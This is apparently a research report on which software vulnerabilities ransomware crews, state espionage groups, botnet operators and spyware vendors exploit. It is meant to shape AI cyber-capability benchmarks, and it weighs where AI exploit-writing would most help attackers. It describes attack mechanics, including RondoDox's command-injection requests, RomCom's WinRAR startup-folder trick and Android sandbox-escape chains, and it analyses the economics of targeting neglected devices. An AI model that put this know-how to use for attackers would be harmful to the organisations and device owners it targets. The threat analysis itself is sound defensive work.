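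The two CVEs make up only about 5 percent of VulnCheck's ransomware list. According to Help Net Security, Mandiant attributes the campaign to a suspected cluster of FIN11, a criminal group long associated with CL0P, partly because the attackers used GOLDVEIN.JAVA to download further malware. GOLDVEIN.JAVA was the malware family Mandiant saw most often in its 2025 investigations.

Analysts also disagree about whether the Oracle campaign belongs in a ransomware distribution. Sadayappan and colleagues exclude pure data theft, so their ransomware figures omit the Oracle intrusions, while VulnCheck includes them. Excluding pure data theft removes most of what CL0P now does. Since 2021 the group has repeatedly used zero-days in file-transfer products, including Accellion, GoAnywhere, MOVEit and Cleo, to steal data from many organisations at once, so it needs only a few bugs a year. The security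 company Emsisoft estimated that the MOVEit attack alone affected more than 2,700 organisations and 95 million people.

The Oracle bug was also one of the three that Mandiant saw attackers exploit most often in 2025, along with the SharePoint and SAP NetWeaver flaws. All three were zero-days in business servers reachable from the internet. No firewall bug made the top three, but this is compatible with the finding that ransomware crews usually get in through firewalls and VPN gateways. The ranking counts exploitation by every kind of attacker, including the suspected Chinese espionage groups that exploited the SAP flaw after its patch. Ransomware crews also spread their attacks on edge devices over at least six bugs, so no single one had to rank high.

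### Exploits compared with other ways in

All these shares cover only attacks that involve an exploit, and most intrusions start some other way. In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's summary of its 2025 investigations, Kutscher (2026) reports that exploits were the most common entry method, at 32 percent of intrusions. Voice phishing, in which the attacker talks an employee into giving access, came second at 11 percent. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) draws on a broader collection of cases and attributes a similar share, 31 percent of breaches, to exploited vulnerabilities. They overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years. In Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026), exploitation accounts for only 24.6 percent of the company's own cases, while 43.9 percent began with a valid account that had no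 second login check.

These figures cover all attackers. Ransomware accounted for 13 percent of Mandiant's investigations, while Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) finds it in 48 percent of breaches, so Verizon's figures reflect ransomware crews much more than Mandiant's do.

For ransomware alone, Mandiant's most common confirmed entry method was "prior compromise", meaning that someone else had already broken in and then sold or handed over the access. It accounted for 30 percent, up from 15 percent in 2024. Sadayappan and colleagues rank exploitation first, at a third of ransomware incidents, but they include suspected entry methods as well as confirmed ones, which probably explains much of the difference. Their colleague Zach Riddle told CyberScoop that exploitation's lead reflects the recurring rise and fall of entry methods more than a growing trend.

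A crew that buys its access may never exploit a firewall. Its distribution includes only the vulnerabilities it exploits after entry, and any firewall bug used to gain access counts in the supplier's distribution. For example, if only the eight driver bugs and three virtualization bugs among VulnCheck's 39 CVEs were exploited after entry, a crew that buys all its access would have a distribution of 73 percent drivers and 27 percent virtualization, with no edge devices. A model that is excellent at breaking into firewalls would not directly help this crew, though it might make access cheaper to buy.

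Ransomware intrusions often begin without an exploited vulnerability. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) describes suppliers who first get in through malicious advertisements and fake browser updates, which trick people into installing malware. If exploits begin a third of ransomware incidents, even a benchmark that matched every entry exploit would not cover how crews got in during the other two thirds.

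### What has changed since 2017–2023

In Recorded Future's older list, about 55 percent of the vulnerabilities that three or more ransomware groups exploited were in Microsoft products, and eleven groups targeted the Exchange email server. Among 2025's new bugs, Fortinet's authentication bypass was linked to the most ransomware groups, with SharePoint second. This suggests that ransomware groups have shifted somewhat from Microsoft products towards edge devices, but the size of the shift is uncertain because the older list covers bugs accumulated over seven years and the 2025 ranking covers only one year's new ones.

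Some targets that were once one group's speciality are now attacked by others. In the older study, ALPHV was the only ransomware group to exploit backup software from Veritas and Veeam. ALPHV has since collapsed or nearly collapsed, but in 2025 attackers still got in through two Veritas bugs from 2021, and groups using Akira and Qilin targeted backup systems generally. CL0P still prefers products that hold a lot of other people's data, but it has moved from file-transfer servers to Oracle's business software.

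Attackers also keep exploiting individual bugs for a long time. The older study links CVE-2021-40539, a flaw in Zoho's password-reset tool, to the Hive group, and Sadayappan and colleagues include the same flaw among the 13 they list for 2025. A reference distribution of only recent CVEs would miss it.

There is little evidence from 2026 so far. Condon and colleagues report that attackers were still using the three ESXi flaws in January, ten months after VMware's customers learned of them. That month, Condon and colleagues also knew of extortion messages in CL0P's name claiming data thefts through an unidentified bug in Gladinet's file-sharing software.

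## What state espionage groups exploit

State espionage groups also attack firewalls and VPN gateways. Charrier and colleagues found that just over half of the zero-days they attributed to these groups in 2025 were in edge devices and security appliances. They attributed at least 10 zero-days to groups linked to China, twice as many as in 2024. These figures exclude attacks by governments that use purchased spyware against phones, because Google counts those cases under the spyware vendors.

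The Record's total of 15 state zero-days includes three "likely" cases that Cybersecurity Dive excludes from its total of 12. According to Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states*, Google suspected China in all three and firmly attributed only seven others to it. If all 10 attributions to China are correct, about five zero-days remain for Russia, the United Arab Emirates and all other states.

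"Just over half" therefore means about eight bugs out of 15, or seven out of 12. With eight out of 15, one more or one fewer bug would change the share to 60 or 47 percent. The 15 are not a random sample of everything these groups exploited, but even if they were, a 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 30 to 75 percent.

The yearly totals vary just as much. Google attributed 12 zero-days to China-linked groups in 2023, five in 2024 and at least 10 in 2025. It also revises old counts as past attacks come to light. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) reported 97 zero-days exploited by all attackers in 2023, and Google now counts 100.

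### Why spies attack edge devices

Most traffic between an organisation's network and the internet passes through its firewall or VPN gateway. An intruder who controls the device can watch that traffic and attack the internal network from a machine that other computers trust. Most such edge devices lack monitoring software, and Charrier and colleagues note that investigators have trouble collecting evidence from them after a break-in.

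This suits a group that wants to read a ministry's or phone company's data for years. Charrier and colleagues describe China-linked groups using edge devices to keep "long-term footholds in strategic networks". Owners also keep the devices in service for a long time, sometimes after the maker has stopped fixing them. The Record reports that in early 2026 US officials ordered federal civilian agencies to remove edge devices that no longer received security updates.

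Long access to a network can also help a group find its next vulnerability. In a 2025 campaign that Google attributes to Chinese espionage operators, intruders used malware called Brickstorm to target technology companies' intellectual property, potentially including source code and internal development documents. Charrier and colleagues think the intruders could use this material to find new bugs in the companies' products, but they do not name a zero-day that came from stolen code. A group that stole a closed-source appliance's source code could give it to an AI model, while outside researchers do not have that code. A test that gives the model only the finished product would then underestimate how much the model could help that group.

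### A wider count of state and other targeted attacks

Google's figures cover only zero-days. Condon and colleagues also include bugs that attackers first exploited after a patch. They count 52 CVEs from 2025 that named threat actors had exploited by the end of the year. The count leaves out ransomware crews and botnets, but it mixes state groups with other "advanced persistent threats" (APTs), skilled groups that pursue chosen targets over long periods.

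| Product type | CVEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise software | 18 | 35% |
| Network edge devices | 17 | 33% |
| Browsers and mobile devices | 3 | 6% |
| Open-source software | 3 | 6% |
| Drivers | 2 | 4% |
| Operating systems | 2 | 4% |
| File transfer | 1 | 2% |
| Other | 6 | 12% |

Edge devices make up a third of this list and just over half of Google's. VulnCheck includes n-days, which probably explains part of the gap, since many groups exploit business servers soon after a bug becomes public. The categories also differ, because Google's figure combines edge devices with security appliances.

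Enterprise software leads edge devices by only one CVE, and that lead depends on how related bugs are counted. Four of the year's CVEs are SharePoint bugs, and two of them exist because Microsoft's first fixes for the other two were incomplete. If the four counted as one, enterprise software would have 15 and edge devices would lead, unless related edge-device bugs were merged too. It is safer to say that the two types together make up about two thirds of the list. Browsers, mobile devices and operating systems together account for only five of the 52 CVEs, so a model's success against browsers and kernels would be weak evidence that it could help with most of the attacks on this list.

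The list also leaves out hundreds of CVEs that Condon and colleagues tracked for suspected state or other APT activity, because the evidence was too weak for a definite attribution. If those bugs are in different products from the 52 on the list, the shares in the table could be far off.

### Differences between states

"State espionage" is too broad a category for a reference distribution. In its 2024 data, Google attributed five zero-days to China and five to North Korea. According to CyberInsider, the five attributed to China were all in security and networking equipment, while the five attributed to North Korea were in Chrome and Windows. Pooling them gives a distribution split evenly between network equipment and desktop software, which describes neither country.

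A pooled distribution can also change even if no group changes its targets. Google attributed no zero-days to North Korea in 2025. If China-linked groups had exploited the same mix as in 2024, network equipment's share of the two countries' combined zero-days would have risen from 50 to 100 percent only because North Korea had dropped out of the count.

The Chinese mix probably became broader. If about eight of the 15 state zero-days in 2025 were in edge devices and security appliances, at least two of the 10 Chinese ones must have been in something else. But three of those 10 were only "likely" Chinese, and the seven firmly attributed ones could all have been in edge devices or security appliances.

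#### North Korea and Iran

North Korean groups kept exploiting vulnerabilities in 2025. Condon and colleagues found that the number of active groups linked to the country stayed about the same. They connect North Korean activity to a flaw in the file archiver WinRAR and to React2Shell, a flaw in server software for websites built with React, a programming library. Attackers linked to North Korea exploited React2Shell in December, soon after it became public. The country may therefore have moved from zero-days towards n-days, or its zero-days may be among the 48 that Google could not attribute to anyone.

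North Korea is also hard to place among the four types of attacker. Google's 2024 report, which Information Security Buzz quotes, describes North Korean groups as "mixing espionage and financially motivated operations". They may have used some of the Chrome and Windows zero-days more for theft than for spying.

For Iran, there is almost no data to build a distribution from. Four Iranian groups that exploited vulnerabilities in 2024 had no confirmed exploit activity in 2025, and Condon and colleagues found React2Shell to be the only recent vulnerability with an Iranian attribution. They suggest regional conflict may be the reason. A benchmark that matched Iran's 2025 record would have only one task, which is too few for a useful test.

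#### Russia

The best-documented Russian case is RomCom, which prefers client-side attacks, in which the victim opens a malicious file or web page and the exploit runs on the victim's own computer. According to Condon and colleagues, the group has used flaws in Microsoft Office, a more complex exploit for the Firefox browser and, in 2025, the WinRAR flaw. These attacks require deceiving someone, but the group doesn't have to break through the firewall.

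RomCom and the China-linked groups that attack firewalls both use zero-days, but an AI model would have to do different work for each. RomCom exploits desktop programs, which are often easy to obtain and run, while the other groups exploit network equipment that researchers cannot easily copy. RomCom can't be treated as typical of Russian espionage, because it also attacks for money and Condon and colleagues name other active Russia-linked groups, including Primitive Bear and Paper Werewolf.

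#### China

Condon and colleagues report a 52 percent rise in attributions to China-linked threat actors in 2025. Unattributed activity fell sharply at the same time, so part of the rise may come from analysts identifying attackers they would previously have left unnamed. Google's count also rose, from five zero-days to at least 10. Both increases are some evidence of more China-linked activity, but they do not show that it grew by half or doubled.

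China-linked groups also differ in which vulnerabilities they exploit. Charrier and colleagues attribute zero-day attacks on Ivanti's VPN gateways to a group they call UNC5221, and attacks on Juniper routers to another called UNC3886. Earth Lamia, a China-linked group active since at least 2023, mostly exploits known bugs in internet-facing servers. It first targeted financial companies, then added IT companies, universities and governments. It has targeted bugs in GitLab and TeamCity, which programmers use to store and build code, and in Craft CMS, which runs websites. These bugs are easy to exploit, and many vulnerable servers are exposed.

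Earth Lamia's attacks on SAP NetWeaver show how quickly such a group can start exploiting a flaw after others have. The security company ReliaQuest disclosed the zero-day on 22 April 2025. A public template for testing servers for the flaw appeared on 26 April, and two days later another company saw a second wave of attacks, which Trend Micro attributed to Earth Lamia.

Earth Lamia apparently tried to exploit React2Shell before any working exploit was public. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, reported that the group tried exploits from the code-sharing site GitHub within hours of the disclosure, but VulnCheck's exploit developers found that every public exploit was fake or useless until a couple of days later. A model that could write a working exploit from the patch in those first hours might have helped Earth Lamia a great deal. Such a model would probably matter less to a group that already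 had its own zero-day. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told Cybersecurity Dive that China-linked groups have "a significant zero-day development ecosystem" that includes companies, universities and government.

A distribution for one country, or better still one group, avoids mixing such different attackers but leaves fewer cases to count. Google's figures for 2023 to 2025 add up to at least 27 zero-days for China-linked groups. With five product types and four bug classes, there are 20 combinations, so 27 zero-days would average fewer than two per combination.

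*VulnGym* (Della Penna, Parracino and colleagues, 2026) simulates attacks by APT41, a Chinese group, and APT28, a Russian one. Each simulated group can exploit bugs in the products it is known to target, and both can also exploit bugs in CISA's catalogue. The catalogue includes bugs exploited by every kind of attacker, so adding it makes the two groups look more alike than their own records would.

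### Zero-days and known bugs

An older study found that most campaigns by APT groups did not use zero-days, although public discussion of state hacking concentrates on them. Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022), in *Software Updates Strategies*, collected 352 campaigns by 86 APT groups between 2008 and January 2020. They started from the groups listed in MITRE's ATT&CK, a public database of attackers and their methods, and read more than 500 technical reports and blog posts. Two researchers extracted the date, CVEs and method of attack for each campaign, and a third settled disagreements. Most of the groups were spies, but some were criminals, such as FIN8.

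The team could identify an exploited software vulnerability in only 162 of the 352 campaigns (46 percent). In 119 of those (73 percent), the attackers used only vulnerabilities that already had a public entry in the US National Vulnerability Database.

Counting vulnerabilities instead of campaigns makes unknown bugs look more important. Attackers exploited about 40 percent of the vulnerabilities in the study before the bugs had a public entry, but only 27 percent of the 162 campaigns exploited any bug that early. The shares differ because groups keep reusing a bug after it becomes known. If one campaign exploits a bug before publication and nine others exploit it afterward, a count of vulnerabilities records one zero-day, even though nine of the ten campaigns used a known bug. Google's yearly count is also a count of vulnerabilities, so although it records well which bugs began as zero-days,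 it is a poor guide to how often state groups need one.

The 73 percent does not exactly match Google's definition of n-days, because Di Tizio and colleagues divide bugs by the date of the public entry and Google divides them by the date of the patch. An attacker can exploit a bug that is public but has no patch yet, or one that the maker has fixed without publishing an entry. Most campaigns would probably be classified the same way under either definition, but a few would change.

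Known bugs worked because organisations were slow to install updates. Di Tizio and colleagues studied campaigns against Microsoft Office, Acrobat Reader and three other common programs, and calculated how many could have succeeded against an organisation that updated at a given speed. An organisation that updated at once would have been open to between 22 and 58 percent of the campaigns, depending on whether the update or the attack came first when both fell in the same month. One that waited three months would have been open to between 72 and 75 percent. Spies have little reason to use a zero-day against a target that waits that long, since each use risks exposing the vulnerability.

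#### A distribution from before the turn to edge devices

The products in the study are very different from those in the 2025 lists. Of the 162 campaigns that exploited a vulnerability, 68 (42 percent) exploited one in Microsoft Office and 35 (22 percent) exploited one in Flash Player, which once played video and animation in browsers. Targeted emails played a part in 122. Only seven campaigns, about 4 percent, broke in through an internet-facing application, the category that would include most attacks on firewalls and VPN gateways.

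Some of the product figures are artefacts of the counting method. Di Tizio and colleagues counted every product that a CVE affects, because the reports rarely identify which program the attackers exploited. One frequently used bug, CVE-2012-0158, affects Office, a database server and two other Microsoft products. The database server therefore appears in 12 percent of the campaigns, although the attackers may have exploited the bug through Office every time.

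Even so, Office bugs went from appearing in two fifths of campaigns to almost none of the best-known cases of 2025, and counting rules alone can't explain a drop that large. Condon and colleagues say that exploitable Office vulnerabilities have become less frequent and that browser exploits often stop working reliably after a while. Adobe ended support for Flash in 2020, and monitoring software has made laptops riskier to attack. Researchers have probably also become better at looking for intruders on edge devices, which would make the shift look larger than it was.

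A benchmark built to match the campaigns that Di Tizio and colleagues studied would target Flash in more than a fifth of its tasks. The finding about known bugs may be less out of date than the product shares, because it describes how groups save effort, but nobody has repeated the study for campaigns that start at edge devices. Updating a firewall, unlike updating a laptop, often interrupts the whole organisation's connection, so known bugs should be at least as useful against firewalls as against laptops.

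Recent evidence also suggests that the distinction between zero-days and n-days matters less than it did. Charrier and colleagues observe that more Chinese groups now exploit bugs close to the day of disclosure, and they take this as a sign that the groups develop exploits faster and share them more. A group with a working exploit within a day of the patch can attack nearly as many unprotected machines as one that had it the day before. A benchmark task that gives the agent a description of the bug resembles this situation fairly well, if the product is one the group would attack.

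### Bug classes

Charrier and colleagues found that security and networking products often failed to check their input or fully check users' permissions. Authentication and authorisation bypasses were common in edge devices, whereas use-after-free bugs were the most common flaws in browsers and kernels. The 2024 figures were similar. Information Security Buzz reports that use-after-free errors, command injection and cross-site scripting (planting code in a web page to run in another visitor's browser) were the three most common types of flaw overall, and that command and code injection were especially common in enterprise networking and security tools.

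These patterns come from attacks by every kind of attacker, so they show which bugs are common in a product and only indirectly which ones spies exploit. The named cases with a link to state groups are more mixed:

| Product | Type of product | Bug class | State-linked users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivanti Connect Secure | VPN gateway | Memory corruption | UNC5221 (China) |
| Juniper MX | Router | Improper isolation | UNC3886 (China) |
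| Microsoft SharePoint | Document server | Deserialization | Several China-linked groups |
| SAP NetWeaver | Business platform | Unrestricted file upload | Earth Lamia (China) and others |
| WinRAR | Desktop program | Path traversal | RomCom (Russia) and others |

Neither of the two edge-device bugs is an injection or an authentication bypass. The Ivanti flaw is a stack-based buffer overflow, which can overwrite data that determines what the program does next. Condon and colleagues list another stack-based overflow in the same product among the most targeted bugs of 2025. Some of the spies' most important attacks on edge devices therefore require more than simple injection exploits. An agent that exploits memory corruption well in open-source programs might have some of the right skills for the Ivanti gateway, but it would have to work without the source code that most benchmarks supply,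 because the gateway is closed-source.

The WinRAR case is unexpected in the opposite way, since it is a desktop attack without memory corruption. The flaw only lets an attacker write a file to a chosen location when the victim unpacks an archive. RomCom used it to put a malicious program in a temporary folder and a shortcut to that program in the Windows Startup folder, so Windows ran the program at the next login. To reproduce this, an agent would need little skill with memory corruption, but it would have to work out that writing a file was enough to get code running.

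About eight of the 2025 zero-days in edge devices and security appliances were attributed to states. Divided among four bug classes, they would average two per class, too few to show which class is most common.

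## What botnet operators exploit

Botnet operators leave a much fuller record than spies, because they attack every machine they can reach, including honeypots. They earn money from the number of machines they capture, so a simple formula gives the value of an exploit to them:

$$V = N \cdot u \cdot w - C$$

$N$ is the number of machines of the right type that the operator can reach, $u$ is the fraction on which the exploit works, $w$ is what one captured machine earns before the operator loses it, and $C$ is the cost of obtaining and using the exploit.

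Suppose an operator earns 50 cents from each captured router (all numbers here are invented). If the operator can reach 100,000 routers of a popular model and 30 percent of them lack the patch, an old exploit brings in $15,000, and copying it from a public website might cost $200 of someone's time. A zero-day could work on all 100,000 and bring in $50,000, but finding or buying one might cost more than that. It would also soon stop being secret, because botnets end up attacking honeypots, which record the exploits used against them.

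Home routers, cameras and video recorders suit this business because $u$ stays high for years. Condon and colleagues point out that many of these devices remain unpatched indefinitely. Companies usually patch their servers sooner, but one bug in popular web software can expose a huge number of servers at once, and a server has much more computing power than a router. Operators therefore have reason to exploit new bugs in web software quickly, but have less need to hurry with old bugs in home devices.

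### RondoDox

RondoDox, a botnet that appeared in May 2025, fits this pattern fairly well. Its operators use it to flood other people's systems with traffic and to mine cryptocurrency. Trend Micro's *The Industrialization of Botnets* calls it a "shotgun" because the operators try many exploits on large networks, where at least one device is likely to be unpatched.

Godinho's *RondoDox Botnet*, an analysis from the security company Bitsight, describes how an attack works. The operators' server sends a web request to a router's settings page with a command hidden in a form field. The router runs the command, which downloads a script. The script removes rival malware, then tries versions of the botnet program for 18 kinds of processor until one runs. Only the first request has to suit the device, so adding a new device model to the botnet takes little work once an exploit exists.

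The number of vulnerabilities that botnet operators are found to exploit depends on who counted and for how long. Trend Micro's *RondoDox* lists products from more than 30 vendors, while Condon and colleagues count only the CVEs whose exploits reached their own sensors.

| Analysis | Period | Vulnerabilities | Without a CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend Micro | June to autumn 2025 | 56 | 18 (32%) |
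| Condon and colleagues | October 2025 to January 2026 | 38 | Not counted |
| Godinho | May 2025 to February 2026 | 174 | 26 (15%) |

A distribution built from CVEs alone would therefore miss between about a seventh and a third of what RondoDox exploits. Godinho found public exploits for 15 of the 26 bugs without a CVE. He found none for the other 11, so the operators may have written those exploits, bought them, or copied them from an obscure source.

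Trend Micro gives both a product and a bug class for each vulnerability, so its list comes close to a proper reference distribution. The published table has 54 rows, two fewer than the stated total. Sorted by product, they look roughly like this:

| Product type | Command injection | Other classes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routers | 32 | 3 | 35 |
| Cameras and video recorders | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Storage and other devices | 4 | 0 | 4 |
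| Server software | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Product unknown | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 49 | 5 | 54 |

Command injection bugs make up 91 percent of the 54 entries on the list, and those in routers alone make up 59 percent. Only two entries, or 4 percent, are memory corruption bugs. Trend Micro files all 18 bugs without a CVE under command injection, including four in products it could not identify, so those labels may be less reliable. Leaving out all 18 lowers the command injection share only to 86 percent. No vendor dominates, although D-Link has nine entries.

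Trend Micro also repeats a claim that a "loader-as-a-service" delivers RondoDox together with other botnets' malware. If it does, some of these exploits would belong in several operators' distributions. Godinho examined the exposed web page behind the claim and concluded that it was only a log of incoming web requests.

### How old the bugs are

The CVE numbers in Trend Micro's list run from 2014 to 2025, and half of them date from 2023 or later. These dates make the vulnerabilities look newer than they are, because some old bugs received their numbers late. *No Spring Chicken* (Al Alsadi, Sameshima and colleagues, 2022), a study of exploits in captured malware, dates a public exploit for a Netgear router to 2013 and one for a series of Linksys routers to 2014. Trend Micro's list appears to include the same two bugs, with CVE numbers from 2024 and 2025.

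The same problem affects yearly totals. Condon and colleagues count 23 CVEs with 2025 numbers that botnets had exploited by the end of that year, down 53 percent from the year before. One of the 23 is a command injection bug in a Vacron video recorder that, according to Al Alsadi and colleagues, has had a public exploit since 2017. Botnets therefore probably started exploiting fewer than 23 new bugs in 2025.

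RondoDox's operators also add some bugs much faster than others. They began exploiting React2Shell, the flaw in software for building websites, three days after its disclosure, but took more than eight months to add a flaw in the wiki software XWiki. Of the eleven recent CVEs that Godinho dated, they added three slightly before publication or within a week after it, and most of the rest more than three months after it.

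They also drop exploits readily. Godinho saw 84 of the 174 vulnerabilities (48 percent) exploited on only one day each, which suggests that the operators try an exploit and keep it if it captures enough machines. The number in use peaked at 49 in one day in October 2025. In early January 2026 it fell from about 40 to two, React2Shell and a 2023 bug in the server software Apache ActiveMQ. Condon and colleagues' sensors still recorded attacks on XWiki until 18 January, so the operators were using at least one other exploit, but all three bugs are in server software. A distribution based on RondoDox's exploits in October would consist mostly of command injection in home devices, while one based on January would include few home devices.

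### Exploits inside captured malware

Besides running honeypots, researchers can capture a botnet's program and look for the exploits it carries, including those it has not yet used.

Al Alsadi and colleagues looked for exploits in 17,720 malware files from 2015 to 2020. The files came from a honeypot in Japan, a public collection of links to malware, and an older archive. The team ran programs from the first two sources in an isolated environment and recorded what the programs tried to attack. They also reverse-engineered by hand one program from each of 156 groups of similar programs, then searched the archive for the exploits they had found. Malware from 2015 and 2016 spread only by guessing passwords, but by late 2020 a single program could carry 35 exploits.

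The team identified 63 exploits for 68 vulnerabilities. Twenty-one of the vulnerabilities (31 percent) had no CVE, almost the same share as in Trend Micro's list for RondoDox.

The study's bug classes are harder to use, because it labels more than half of the vulnerabilities "remote code execution". That term describes what an attacker achieves and leaves open which programming error made it possible. The Netgear and Linksys bugs have this label, for instance, although Trend Micro classifies them as command injection. The study also gives the number of malware samples that carried each exploit, so its table allows two different counts:

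| Label in the study | Vulnerabilities | Appearances in malware |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 25 (37%) | 2,118 (71%) |
| Remote code execution | 38 (56%) | 807 (27%) |
| Other | 5 (7%) | 79 (3%) |
| Total | 68 | 3,004 |

Command injection makes up at least 37 percent of the 68 vulnerabilities and at least 71 percent of the 3,004 appearances. The true shares are probably much higher, because some of the bugs in the second row are also command injections. Only two of the vulnerabilities are labelled as buffer overflows, and they account for nine appearances.

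Similarly, routers account for about 40 percent of the vulnerabilities but 80 percent of the appearances, and one bug in a Huawei home router accounts for 31 percent. The routers' high share may be partly due to the honeypot collection, which includes only programs for MIPS, a type of processor common in routers. But routers still make up 71 percent in the collection of malware links, which covers many processors.

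Malware authors added an exploit a median of 26 months after the bug became public. An exploit then stayed in use for an average of 23 months, a figure that was still growing when the study ended. For bugs published between September 2018 and August 2020, the average delay was 129 days. This does not show that malware authors had become faster, because a study that ended in 2020 could not include a 2019 bug that malware first exploited in 2022.

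*The 2022-2023 IoT Botnet Report*, by the security vendor CUJO AI, has newer figures. It found exploits in 26 percent of 6,471 malicious programs from July 2022 to January 2023, up from 8 percent in 2021. The number of targeted vulnerabilities rose from 20 to 55. In the company's earlier data they were all injection bugs, but the newer data includes other types.

A study that looks for exploits only inside captured programs could miss all 174 of the vulnerabilities Godinho found in RondoDox's attacks. RondoDox's operators send their exploits from separate servers, and according to Godinho, the program on infected devices does not scan for new victims or exploit them. By contrast, Mirai, an older botnet whose source code is public, spreads by having infected devices attack others, so its program contains exploits.

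### Few vulnerabilities, many attacks

Botnets account for only a small share of the CVEs in a catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Condon and colleagues found that attackers had exploited 422 CVEs with 2025 numbers by the end of that year. Of these, 23 (about 5 percent) had known botnet activity.

Counting attempts gives a very different result. RondoDox alone made up to 15,000 attempts in one day on Bitsight's honeypots. By late January 2026, VulnCheck's sensors had recorded more than 26,000 attempts by botnets and other attackers to exploit React2Shell. Over a longer period, the same sensors recorded just over 400 attempts against a command injection bug in ICTBroadcast, a program for call centres.

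Pooling such data can make one botnet's methods look typical of all attackers. Suppose sensors record 15,000 attempts from a botnet, 500 from a ransomware crew and 50 from an espionage group. If 90 percent of the botnet's attempts are command injection and none of the others' are, command injection makes up 87 percent of all attempts. Averaging the three attackers' own shares gives 30 percent. A general exploitation benchmark with tasks chosen to match the 87 percent figure would mostly represent the botnet.

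The number of attempts is a poor measure of an exploit's value, even to the botnet's own operators. RondoDox's operators send exploits for different products to the same machine, hoping that one works. If they send 49 exploits to every address, each exploit gets about 2 percent of the attempts, even if 48 of them capture nothing. The number of machines each exploit captures would be a much better measure.

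### What AI could add

When a working exploit is already public, a model that can write another one helps attackers little. For React2Shell, an AI could have saved RondoDox's operators at most about three days. It might have saved them months on some of the other bugs, if they were waiting for someone to publish the details. But when most owners never install the patch, nearly as many devices are still vulnerable months later, so a head start is worth less to botnet operators than to a ransomware crew attacking companies that update.

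A model could also correct the operators' mistakes. RondoDox's first attacks stopped after 12 minutes, apparently because the operators had sent the data in the wrong format. In another case, the operators' exploit identifies itself as a "Mozilla" browser, but the vulnerable product rejects any request that does so. Someone who could test the exploit against the product would probably find this error quickly, so a fairly modest AI system might help these operators more than their access to public exploits suggests.

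Published AI-written exploits have a poor record so far. Condon and colleagues describe an apparently AI-generated repository that is presented as a login bypass for TP-Link routers but labelled with the CVE number of an unrelated Linux kernel bug. They found many others that do nothing. This is weak evidence about what current models can do, because people can publish code without testing it. Claude Mythos Preview's results on ExploitGym show that a model with a target to test against can write working exploits for bugs that are much harder to exploit than a typical command injection.

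AI could have a larger effect by making it profitable to attack the many device models that nobody has bothered with. In the invented example above, suppose the operator can reach only 2,000 cameras of an obscure model and an exploit would work on 60 percent of them. Those 1,200 cameras would earn $600, so the operator would lose money by paying someone $5,000 to find a bug and write the exploit. If AI cut that cost to $100, the operator would make $500. Fifty such models would supply 60,000 devices, twice as many as the popular router. Each device might also be worth more, because rival botnets would not be competing for it.

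This could plausibly start with command injection bugs, which are common in cheap devices and usually simple to exploit. Researchers already automate part of the search. *Operation Mango* looks for bugs that let outside input reach a dangerous function, and it doesn't need the source code. It explains that tools that analyse a program without running it find more bugs but raise more false alarms, while tools that run the program are more accurate but have trouble getting device software to start. A capable model could help sort the real bugs from the false alarms. A criminal can also test an exploit on strangers' devices instead of in an emulator. Getting the device's software can still be difficult, and *Corpus Christi* (2024) notes that it may be encrypted.

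How much this would add depends on how many vulnerable devices the neglected models account for in total. The captured malware suggests that a few popular products matter most, since the four most common exploits account for 56 percent of all appearances. RondoDox's operators also cut back from about 40 vulnerabilities to a handful, although most of the exploits were already written and took almost no effort to keep. Perhaps too few of the devices they gave up were left to be worth attacking, in which case making exploits easier to develop for even rarer models would not help much. But other botnets were also attacking those devices, so the poor returns are weaker evidence about models with no known exploit. A benchmark of RondoDox's known bugs would not settle the question, because it would mostly measure help that the operators do not need.

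## What commercial spyware vendors exploit

In 2025, Google's analysts attributed more zero-days to commercial spyware vendors than to state espionage groups, for the first time since Google began tracking zero-days. They attributed 18 to vendors and 15 to state groups, or 15 and 12 if "likely" attributions are excluded.

The vendors lead by three bugs either way, so moving two bugs from vendors to states would reverse the order. The change also seems to come more from a fall in state zero-days than from growth among vendors. Google Threat Analysis Group's *Buying Spying* reports that Google's own analysts discovered 25 zero-days in 2023 and linked 20 of them to vendors. If Google counted the same way in both years, it must also have attributed at least 20 zero-days to states for 2023, because vendors had never led before 2025. By 2025, the vendors' total would then have fallen by at least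 two and the states' by at least five.

Vendors mostly attack phones and browsers. Known cases also involve messaging apps and the software that opens images, because phones often process messages and images before the owner decides whether to trust the sender. Some vendors also attack computers. Daily Sabah's *Israeli firm used online ads to run vast spy operation* reports that spyware from the Israeli vendor Candiru compromised 45 Windows devices at Al Jazeera in 2024 and 2025.

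### From a web page to the whole phone

A web page can contain code written by a stranger, so browsers run that code in a sandbox, a part of the program with little access to the rest of the phone. A typical exploit chain starts in the sandbox or in a media parser, the code that decodes image and video files. A second exploit gets the attackers out of the sandbox and into a part of the phone with more privileges, and a third gives them control of the kernel, the core of the operating system, which determines what every app can read. Spyware with that control can collect messages from all the victim's apps and switch on the microphone.

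Charrier and colleagues examined the sandbox escapes that researchers discovered in 2025, and none was a general attack on the browser's own sandbox. Attackers instead exploited parts of the operating system, or the software for the phone's graphics chip, which the browser uses to draw pages. Two of the chains worked against Android phones:

| Step | Phones with Qualcomm graphics | Phones with Arm graphics |
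|---|---|---|
| Browser | CVE-2024-0519 | CVE-2025-5419 |
| Graphics library | CVE-2025-27038 | CVE-2025-6558 |
| Kernel | CVE-2023-33106 | CVE-2025-38352 |

Each of these escapes works only on phones with the graphics chip it targets. A vendor whose customers may target anyone therefore needs several chains, and must replace a chain whenever a manufacturer fixes one of its bugs. Google does not name the attackers who used these two chains, but it says that spyware vendors in particular have found new ways past such barriers.

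### A single bug in Samsung's image library

Some attacks need only one exploit. Between July 2024 and February 2025, several suspicious image files appeared on VirusTotal, a website that scans files for malware. Charrier and colleagues found that the files exploited a memory corruption bug in a Samsung library for reading images. A system service on Samsung phones regularly scans new pictures, including those saved by WhatsApp, and runs this library without a sandbox. An attacker who takes over the service can copy the photos and videos on the phone.

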